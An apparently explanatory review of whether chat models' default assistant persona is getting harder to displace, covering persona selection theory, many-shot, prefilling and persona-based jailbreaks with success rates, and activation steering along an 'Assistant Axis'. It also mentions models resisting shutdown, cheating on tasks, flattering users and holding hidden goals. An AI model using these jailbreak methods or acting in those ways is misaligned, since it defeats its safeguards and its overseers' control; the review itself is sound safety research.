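# Whether the assistant persona has become harder to displace in successive model generations

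## The assistant persona and what it means to displace it

By default, chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer as one character, a polite, well-informed AI system that helps with whatever the user brings. The networks behind them can also write as many other characters. A user can ask the model to play a pirate, or try to talk it into a persona that ignores its rules. Researchers with access to the network's internal activity can alter it to push the model towards a different voice as it writes, a method called activation steering. Sometimes a model drifts from its usual manner during a long conversation, although nobody asked it to.

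In this literature, a *persona* is a character, with traits and a manner of speaking, that a model can write as. The *default assistant* is the persona a chat model shows when nothing in the context calls for another. *Displacement* is a change after which another persona governs the output, and *persona drift* is displacement that builds up over a session without any single prompt requiring it. Whether the default assistant is harder to displace in the models of 2026 than in those of 2022 is partly a matter of measurement, but it also depends on what the assistant is and what counts as displacing it.

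### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, developers adjust a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. The result, before any training as an assistant, is called a *base model*. People wrote nearly all of the training text, and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what people want and how they talk. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, unaware that he is applying for the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. The same is true of a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum, and by learning to continue all these kinds of text, the model learns to portray many different characters.

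A base model can already serve as a rough assistant if the developer formats its input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after a few sample conversations, and lets the model fill in the assistant's lines. *Post-training* (supervised examples, reinforcement learning, training on character) then changes the model's weights to make those lines more helpful and less harmful. The essay *preface to simulacra and simulators* points out that the prompting has to come first, because the model must be playing an assistant character before reward and punishment can make that character its "default identity".

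This way of thinking predates most of the models in question. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators and the characters they produce as simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted these terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* and illustrated them with the game of twenty questions. When a chat model plays the side that thinks of an object, it never settles on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. On the paper's account, the model likewise holds a range of characters compatible with the text so far, and each new line narrows that range.

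The opening description of the assistant therefore has no special influence on the model. As a conversation goes on, new text extends or overwrites that description, and a user can steer the model into a quite different role, deliberately or by accident. Shanahan and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened users and declared its love for one. They also warned against reading such episodes as the model's true self showing through. They argued that the base model has no authentic voice and is "role-play all the way down". However, they were mainly considering the raw base model, and much of the current dispute is about how far post-training changes this.

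*the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that developers at first specified the assistant very thinly and that models filled in the rest, partly from what people had written about language models. A thinly specified character leaves some of the model's behavior to chance. In a comment under the essay, nostalgebraist contrasted refusals that follow from a well-drawn character with the present situation, in which users must wonder whether the model will, on a particular run, interpret the character as someone who would comply. One reader objected that the character a model absorbs may not be the assistant at all, since models sometimes cheat on tasks or resist shutdown, while the assistant, if asked, denies that it would resist. nostalgebraist's April 2026 post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, raises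 a related worry about newer models. If the default persona is itself unclear, it is hard to tell when a model has departed from it.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They credit the basic idea to janus, Shanahan, nostalgebraist and others; their contribution was to name it and state it precisely. Pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas, which includes many guesses about whether an "Assistant" is helpful, rude, manipulative or something else. Post-training acts as evidence about which guess is right. When developers train the network to give a certain reply, versions of the assistant that would have given that reply become more likely, and the others less likely. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further.

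The central claim of Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, is that the refinements take place roughly within the space of personas that already existed.

The best support comes from training whose effects extend beyond the trained task. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests also starts to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common as skills, but a person who slips security holes into someone's program is more likely to be malicious, and the network appears to generalize about the assistant in the same way. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same examples no longer produce a broadly malicious model, presumably because complying with a request isn't evidence of malice.

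A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Marks and colleagues explain some successful jailbreaks without assuming that the assistant has been displaced. A prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gives the network overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything, so the network changes its estimate of the assistant's traits. Meaningless strings that researchers find by numerical search probably exploit faults in the network and make it portray the assistant badly. Jailbreak results are therefore indirect evidence about personas, and a fall in jailbreaks could come from repairing such faults.

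### Shoggoth, operating system, router

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant persona explains. They sketch several accounts of what else might be involved, three of which are most relevant here.

The *masked shoggoth* view is named after a meme in which a tentacled alien wears a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, possibly quite inhuman ones, and plays the assistant because doing so serves them. Displacing the assistant could then leave no human-like character in its place. Even if no prompt or long conversation could displace the assistant, that would be only limited reassurance, because the network could still stop playing the role for its own reasons.

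On the *operating system* picture, the network is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. Post-training may still change the engine modestly, for instance by adding a filter that keeps sexual content out of every character's lines. The assistant persona is displaced when evidence in the context makes another character more probable, so the engine runs that one instead.

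The *router* is an intermediate possibility, in which post-training builds a small mechanism that picks which persona speaks. A network trained to keep users engaged, for example, could learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch personas when boredom rises. The system would then pursue engagement even though no single persona did. In another of the paper's examples, a network has two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the network might simply route those questions to Bob, who honestly does not know. If something like this is happening, the default assistant may be several personas taking turns, and resistance to displacement could rise because the router improved, even if no persona changed. According to the paper, such a router would probably be crude and generalise poorly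 to situations unlike its training. The model would then look very resistant to familiar attacks but give way to unfamiliar ones.

The authors do not choose between the pictures, although they think some of their own experiments with text outside the chat format are evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth picture. They are unsure how well the persona selection model will hold up as post-training grows. More post-training gives a network more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no persona, which may weaken one of their reasons for trusting the account. But developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and the authors did not find that personas became a weaker guide to behaviour that year. They think the account could plausibly stay as useful as it has been or become much less useful.

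### Four meanings of "harder"

Someone who reports that a new model's persona is harder to displace may mean that displacing it takes more effort, such as more messages, more hours of an expert's time, or a larger change to the activations. They may also mean that fewer attempts succeed at a fixed level of effort. Usually both are true, but a model might resist 99 of 100 quick attempts and still lose the persona when anyone tries a few hundred times.

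How readily a model adopts a character is separate from how far it then departs from the assistant persona. If a user asks for a pirate and the model talks like one but still declines to help with a poison, only its way of speaking has changed, and the assistant's values still govern the output. The default assistant plays parts on request, so this is not displacement by the definition above. A model whose role-play has become shallower in this way could score as more resistant even if it agrees to every request for a character.

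In the strongest sense, "harder to displace" means that the model has no alternative personas left for a prompt or other intervention to bring out. No number of failed attempts can establish this, because attempts would also fail if the alternatives were present but very unlikely. Most of the disagreement about what rising resistance means is over how to tell these two situations apart.

### Three readings and what each implies

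If resistance to displacement has risen, there could be three explanations. On the *dominance reading*, training has weakened or removed the alternatives to the default assistant inside the network. On the *firmer-selection reading*, those alternatives remain intact, but the network chooses the assistant more reliably. On the *outer-defence reading*, the rise comes from trained refusals and *outer safeguards*, which are the classifiers, monitoring and account rules that operate around a model without changing its weights. Each reading, taken alone, leads to different expectations.

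| Test | Dominance | Firmer selection | Outer defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a working jailbreak | Rises, and no amount of effort yields a fully different character | Rises, but enough effort still works | Rises on the subjects that filters and refusals cover, little elsewhere |
| Outer safeguards off | Resistance stays | Resistance stays | Resistance falls to what refusal training alone provides |
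| Activation steering away from the assistant | Garbled text, or a faint variation on the assistant | A coherent other character, after a stronger push than older models needed | A coherent other character, after the same push as before |
| Long contexts | Drift stays shallow however long the session | Drift sets in later, then goes all the way | Drift as in older models, with blocked or refused replies on covered subjects |
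| Text outside the assistant's turn | The assistant's voice and preferences turn up everywhere | Varied text, much like a base model's | Varied text that breaks off on covered subjects |

Jailbreak time is the least informative row, because all three readings predict that it will rise. Switching off the outer safeguards tests the outer-defence reading but doesn't distinguish dominance from firmer selection. It is also an incomplete test of outer defence, because trained refusals are in the weights and remain active. A better check is to use a character that no policy forbids. If a newer model resists malicious personas but adopts a harmless one as readily as its predecessors did, refusal training probably accounts for most of the resistance.

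The best tests for distinguishing dominance from firmer selection are steering and text outside the assistant's turn, but both can give ambiguous results. Much of the steering evidence concerns the Assistant Axis, the direction in a network's activations that separates the default assistant from the average of other personas. If strong steering produces garbled text, the network may have no other character to produce, or the steering may have been strong enough to break the network. The assistant's preferences can also appear in text outside its turn even when the other characters are intact, if training has increased the weight of the assistant's traits in general.

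All three can be true of one model. Developers can train the character harder, add refusals and install classifiers in a single release, so it is usually more useful to ask how much each contributes.

### The odds, worked through

A numerical example makes the difference between unlikely and absent easier to see. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The example assumes a view that Marks and colleagues discuss, "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which training and prompts both act as evidence about who is speaking. They consider the strict form somewhat too strong, but it is good enough for an example.

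Take two characters, the default assistant and one rival. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives

odds after *n* messages = starting odds × (likelihood ratio of message 1) × … × (likelihood ratio of message *n*).

Suppose post-training leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the assistant over a rival persona, and each message is ten times likelier if the rival is speaking. The odds fall to 100 to 1 after one message, 10 to 1 after two, and even after three. A newer model that starts at 1,000,000 to 1 needs six messages to reach even odds, so its assistant persona is harder to displace in the sense that it takes twice as many messages. After three messages, the newer model still writes as the assistant 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for the older model. But the newer model can still produce the rival just as vividly, and after nine messages it does so 99.9% of the time.

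The table compares a model from which training has erased the rival persona with a copy of the older model behind an output filter that blocks 99 of every 100 replies in the rival's voice. It gives the share of attempts in which a reply from the rival reaches the user.

| Messages | Older model, 1,000 to 1 | Newer model, 1,000,000 to 1 | Rival erased | Older model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
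| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% | 0% | about 1% |
| 9 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 0% | about 1% |

Firmer selection delays the rise of the curve without changing its height. With the filter, the model changes character as early as before, but almost none of the changed output reaches the user, and extra messages cannot raise the rate above 1%. Someone who keeps starting over will still succeed about once in a hundred tries. The old curve returns if the filter is turned off or the subject is one it does not cover. Erasure keeps the rate at zero, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. However, a tester who stopped at three messages and ran a few hundred trials could easily mistake the newer model for the erased one.

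Training might also partly erase a rival persona, leaving a less detailed version in the network. The odds of a switch would then still shift as expected, but the model would produce only a weak imitation of the rival. This would be visible only in the text after the switch, so the size of the change should be measured separately from the odds.

Real models follow this arithmetic closely, at least in a narrow setting. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or some other unusual character would. They then measured how often the model answered the next question in character. Their formula adds the log of the starting odds to the log of the evidence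 from the examples, and treats steering as a shift in the starting odds. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. As the number of examples grew, the rate of in-character answers followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising sharply, and steering made the rise come earlier or later. This is fair support for the odds picture, though yes-or-no answers capture only a small part of a character, and the models they tested had at most nine billion parameters.

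They found that evidence accumulates less than proportionally, so the fiftieth example adds less than the fifth. This changes the earlier comparison of three messages with six. If, again for illustration, total evidence grows with the square root of the number of messages, the model at 1,000 to 1 needs nine messages and the model at 1,000,000 to 1 needs 36. The number of messages rises fourfold while the starting odds only double on the log scale, so large increases in message counts can overstate how much the network has changed.

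*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. It proves that if the ill-behaved component has any weight above zero and the two differ enough, there is a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Under these assumptions, selecting the assistant persona more firmly can make it harder to displace but cannot, by itself, make displacement impossible. The proof does not establish whether anyone would find such a prompt in practice, or whether the prompt would get past a filter.

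Wolf and colleagues also saw preliminary signs, in the LLaMA family of open models, that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour more distinct from the rest. If so, the same training that lowers a rival's starting odds may make each message in the rival's favour count for more. If a model starts at 1,000,000 to 1 against the rival and each message multiplies the rival's odds by a hundred, the odds are even after three messages, as with the older model in the example. Because both models break at the same point, telling them apart requires the whole curve, which turns more steeply when each message counts for more.

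## How developers train the default character and how deep the training goes

In the worked example, post-training set the starting odds in the assistant's favour. Developers have changed this training several times since 2022, mostly by giving the network a fuller description of who the assistant is. A fuller description doesn't by itself make the assistant harder to displace. Most experiments testing this used small open models or commercial ones from 2023.

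### From rated replies to a written character

The standard method in 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback, optimises single replies and doesn't require anyone to describe a character. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic's 2021 specification for its assistant was three words (helpful, honest, harmless), and in its main human-feedback paper a year later the company optimised only for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method can still make the default character firmer, because most of the preferred replies are ones a polite and careful assistant would write. But people's preferences are a noisy guide to that character,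 since people also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI tuned GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model became so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, trains a model to follow a list of written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle from the list, and an AI judge then compares pairs of answers by the same principles. This probably gives the network more consistent evidence about the assistant than many human raters do. However, the early principles mostly covered individual answers, such as whether an answer encouraged violence, and left the assistant's personality largely unspecified.

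Anthropic added "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, described it as a variant of the constitutional method in which researchers write down traits and the model invents user messages relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they express the trait. Because this method targets the character itself, it can shape ordinary conversation as well as responses to dangerous requests, which in principle makes a rival persona less likely on every subject. Anthropic later trained Claude on a long prose description of its character, which a researcher extracted from the model in late 2025. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026.

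OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company intends its models to behave. Under the December 2025 version, quoted text in a message has no authority by default, so a model that follows the spec should not change character because of instructions in a pasted document. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models directly on written policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model without safety training receives the policies in its prompt and reasons through them before answering. OpenAI then trains on the reasoning and answers with the policies removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to recall them. It then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that can see the policies. This could make the default character firmer, because the model learns to check a request before answering it. However, the policies cover categories such as harassment and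 self-harm rather than most of the personality, so any gain may come mainly from better refusals, which would fit the outer-defence reading.

It is hard to say which of these methods made a given commercial model's persona firmer, because developers combine them and Lambert describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. He also points out that outsiders cannot see how much effort a company puts into making its model follow its published document.

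### Stories about AI in the training text

Developers can also influence the character before post-training begins. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Fiction seems to have a similar effect. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock goal of AIs in takeover stories, and the model's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

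In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

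The model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and the stories of well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%, while the stories of badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so results on a separate set of questions they did not cover are more convincing. On that set, the stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and those of badly behaved AIs made no difference.

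The benefit persisted after post-training with supervised examples and preference data. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad stories also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text.

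Training on stories about well-behaved AI still uses next-word prediction, and it should lower the odds of a hostile AI persona before post-training starts. Transcripts of real assistants, which now appear in pre-training text, may have a similar effect. But Tice and colleagues measured which choices the default assistant makes, and a better-behaved default could be just as easy to displace. In their closest test of this, the stories did not protect the models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on examples of bad behavior in a narrow domain. Their experiments also left out reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training at the leading companies.

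### The first few tokens of a reply

Models generate text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of open models, with their base models. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that.

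Safety training had mostly taught these models to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with a refusal phrase, the share of its replies that were harmful fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

The arithmetic shows why this can look safe. The probability of a particular harmful answer is

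P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token).

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it begins one multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has begun. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the product is zero even when the second is as high as in the base model. But the model can still continue a harmful answer when someone else supplies the opening. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given forty tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

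Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write example dialogues don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation, so the reward model rarely penalises it. For these models, the result counts against the dominance reading, since training the model to refuse left its ability to write as a compliant assistant nearly unchanged. However, the result is evidence about compliance rather than character, since a model can refuse in any character's voice.

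The same team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a set that included 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of the reply, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens supplied, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Attacks that append a string found by numerical search still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%. Both the original and improved models were vulnerable to someone who could retrain them. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the original chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

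Later work extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens an average of 2.7 times as strongly across three models.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines what the network still represents once a harmful reply is under way. Its experiments take the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, insert them again partway through the reply, and read the network's activations there. Those activations separate harmful from harmless text much better than activations on the reply's own words do, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. The network can apparently still recognise the harm midway through a harmful answer, but this information is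 easy to find only where the text is marked as the assistant's. That fits a network that keeps both harmful and harmless ways of continuing, with context determining which one it produces.

### How compliance grows with the number of examples

Long prompts allow a better test because the tester can vary the amount of evidence and plot its effect. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented exchanges in which the assistant did things it would normally refuse, then asked a new question. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the method to work on every model they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

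The relationship follows a power law:

average of −log P(harmful reply after *n* examples) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

The left-hand side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. *C* sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, and α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. *K* is the resistance that would remain after unlimited examples. When *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where *C* sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

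This example counts a jailbreak as working once the left-hand side falls to 1, which means a probability of about 37% for a single request. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | *C* | α | *K* | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Higher intercept | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| Flatter slope | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Raised floor | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | No number is enough |

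Anil and colleagues tracked these quantities during training. Ordinary alignment training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. They also trained models specifically to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them on attacks with up to thirty. The intercept rose again, the slope barely moved, and they saw no significant change in *K*.

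The firmer-selection reading predicts a higher intercept and no other change. The harmful way of answering starts out less likely, but adding examples makes it more likely at the same rate as before, with no sign of a limit. If training had removed that way of answering from the network, as with the erased rival in the worked example, *K* should have risen or the slope should have flattened. However, a higher intercept doesn't show that the assistant's *character* has become firmer, because training that only strengthened refusals would also raise the intercept.

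Two further findings suggested that the problem would be hard to fix. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples. And models learn harmless tasks from examples according to the same kind of law, so making a model less sensitive to examples in general would also make it less useful.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which shares an author with the 2024 paper, reports a different result on the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing long runs of bad examples followed by a proper reply. The slope flattened on all four of their test sets and often disappeared. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly susceptible to the attack, while the fine-tuned model gave almost no inappropriate replies and could still learn harmless tasks from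 examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks containing up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, which covered the full range they tested. Anil and colleagues had trained on ten examples and tested on thirty, which may explain much of the disagreement. On one set of harmful questions, attacks still became somewhat more effective as examples were added. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as fits in the context window they used.

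This flat slope probably doesn't support the dominance reading. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried removing from the input the markers that separate user from assistant, which forces an attacker to use makeshift ones. This flattened the slope on the three sets of harmful questions without changing the network's weights. Since cleaning up the input can flatten the slope, the fine-tuning may only have taught the model to stop treating such examples as evidence about the assistant. Anil and colleagues had likewise cut one attack's success rate from 61% to 2% by placing written warnings before and after the prompt. The classifiers that companies run around their models are another separate layer.

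Later results support the broader idea that examples accumulate as evidence. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to some of its measurements on multimodal models, and the curve accurately predicts the rest.

### Trained characters against prompted and steered ones

Jailbreak rates measure only whether a model complies. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can make a personality last by giving three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven different characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice behind helpful advice.

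The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. They had a larger model answer prompts while following these statements, then trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 12,000 texts in character, some reflections on its own personality and some conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on these too.

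To test how lasting the characters were, they took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then guessed which of the eleven characters had written each reply. Models given a character by a system prompt dropped it easily and often went back to sounding like the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Averaged over the three models, the trained characters lasted best. An AI judge also found their replies more coherent than steered ones 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

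In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice and the character-trained model wrote the next one, so the conversation already contained evidence that the speaker was the old assistant. The scores below show how well the classifier recognised the intended character (F1, where 1 is perfect).

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
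| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After the first stage of training, a single reply in the old assistant's style was often enough to bring the old assistant back, so training had changed the default without removing the earlier character. This happened less often after the second stage. Again, it looks as if training made the model select the new character more reliably rather than erasing the old one, but the classifier only sorts replies among eleven characters, so it can't measure how much of the old assistant remains.

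The attempts to break these characters were fairly gentle. Each used one added instruction or one earlier reply, with no search for a prompt that worked and no long conversation. All three models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the training used no reinforcement learning. The results are good evidence that a trained character holds better than the same character set by a prompt. They also show that the original default did little to resist further training, since all three models came with a finished assistant persona and Maiya and colleagues replaced it eleven times in each.

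## Steering a model's activations towards and away from the assistant

Maiya and colleagues steered models to give them new characters. Steering can also test the character a model already has. When prompts fail to bring out other characters, those characters may still be in the network. Steering is a more direct test because it changes the network's internal state, and the researcher can make that change as strong as they like.

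As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many traits seem to correspond to directions. If *h* is the activations at one layer and *v* is a direction of length one, the *projection* ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far along *v* the activations lie. To steer the model, a researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *cv*, where *c* sets the strength, and the network continues generating text from the altered activations.

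Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these tools in *The Assistant Axis* to look for the default assistant in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### A map of 275 characters

The researchers began with 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still identifying as an AI, or not taken it on at all.

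The team then averaged the activations over each role's responses, with separate averages for full and partial role-play, and kept only the averages based on at least ten responses. This gave between 377 and 463 *role vectors* per model. The team computed the default assistant's vector from responses to the same questions, asked with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

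Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Four of these components covered 70% of the variation among role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which is few for a space this large. But these components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat responses. Most of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the response.

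The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan lay towards one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant towards the other. Each role's similarity to this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models agreed less on later components. The second component separated collective beings, such as a swarm, from individuals in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

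Lu and colleagues placed the default assistant on each component, using a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1. The assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from it on the other nine they checked, so it was extreme only on the first. The generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer were among the roles most like it. These positions don't measure how hard the assistant is to displace, since a model can have an extreme default persona and still be easy to steer away from it.

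The *Assistant Axis* itself is a difference of means:

*a* = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully role-played vectors.

At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.) The team recommends the difference of means because the first component may not track likeness to the assistant in every model. This definition matters for the steering results because it makes the far end of the axis an average of pirates, poets, ghosts and economists rather than a single character.

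### Pushing along the axis

The first steering test used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Without steering, the models typically still identify as an AI while playing these roles. Lu and colleagues asked each model five questions about itself, such as "What is your name?", while steering its activations away from the assistant at every token.

Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to lose their assistant identity. When told to be a debugger, the unsteered Qwen gave its name as Qwen, while the steered Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The models differed in the kind of character they adopted.

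| Model | Steered away from the assistant | Steered further |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly non-human characters, often with software-like names | Theatrical, mystical prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly humans with invented pasts | Often still human, sometimes mystical |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and non-human characters about equally; the most likely of the three to leave the assistant | Theatrical, mystical prose |

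Moderate steering produced coherent human characters with names and careers. Under the dominance reading, it should have produced garbled text or a faint variation on the assistant. This is good evidence that these three networks still contained alternatives to the assistant. It is weaker evidence about how readily those alternatives appear unprompted, because every prompt in this test already asked for a role and steering turned partial role-play into full role-play.

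The mystical voice is harder to interpret. It might be a character the models learned from their training text, or what they write when someone pushes their activations outside the normal range. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that the voice may be a shared behavior at the extreme of "average role-playing", which fits the way the axis is built.

The second test used persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of persona and question from a dataset that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The models gave harmful answers to the same kinds of question 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when there was no persona.

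Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful responses considerably, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. For example, when Llama was cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it proposed boycotts and reports to regulators. This is difficult to explain if a trained habit of refusing is all that protects these models, because steering also changed what they wrote when they did not refuse.

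Steering away from the assistant raised the success rate of the persona-based jailbreaks only slightly. They already succeeded most of the time, which left limited room for an increase, and stronger steering made the model's text worse.

### The axis before post-training

If post-training had created the axis, a base model should have nothing corresponding to it. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the matching base models. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength.

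Steering towards the assistant end turned the speakers in the completions into therapists, consultants and other people in supportive or professional work, and mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell sharply. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious. The direction therefore already meant roughly "helpful professional" before post-training, and the association with being an AI seems to have come later.

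In a separate comparison on Gemma, the researchers fed the base model role-play written by the chat model and recorded its activations. The first three components in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the chat model, and vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99. Two closely related networks would be expected to respond alike to identical text. The comparison shows that the base model can tell these characters apart when it reads them, but the steering result is better evidence that the direction also affects what it writes.

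This supports the view that post-training selects a character from an existing range and refines it. It doesn't settle how firmly post-training fixes that character, because a developer could start from an inherited direction and still train the network to stay at one end of it.

### How the subject of a conversation moves the model

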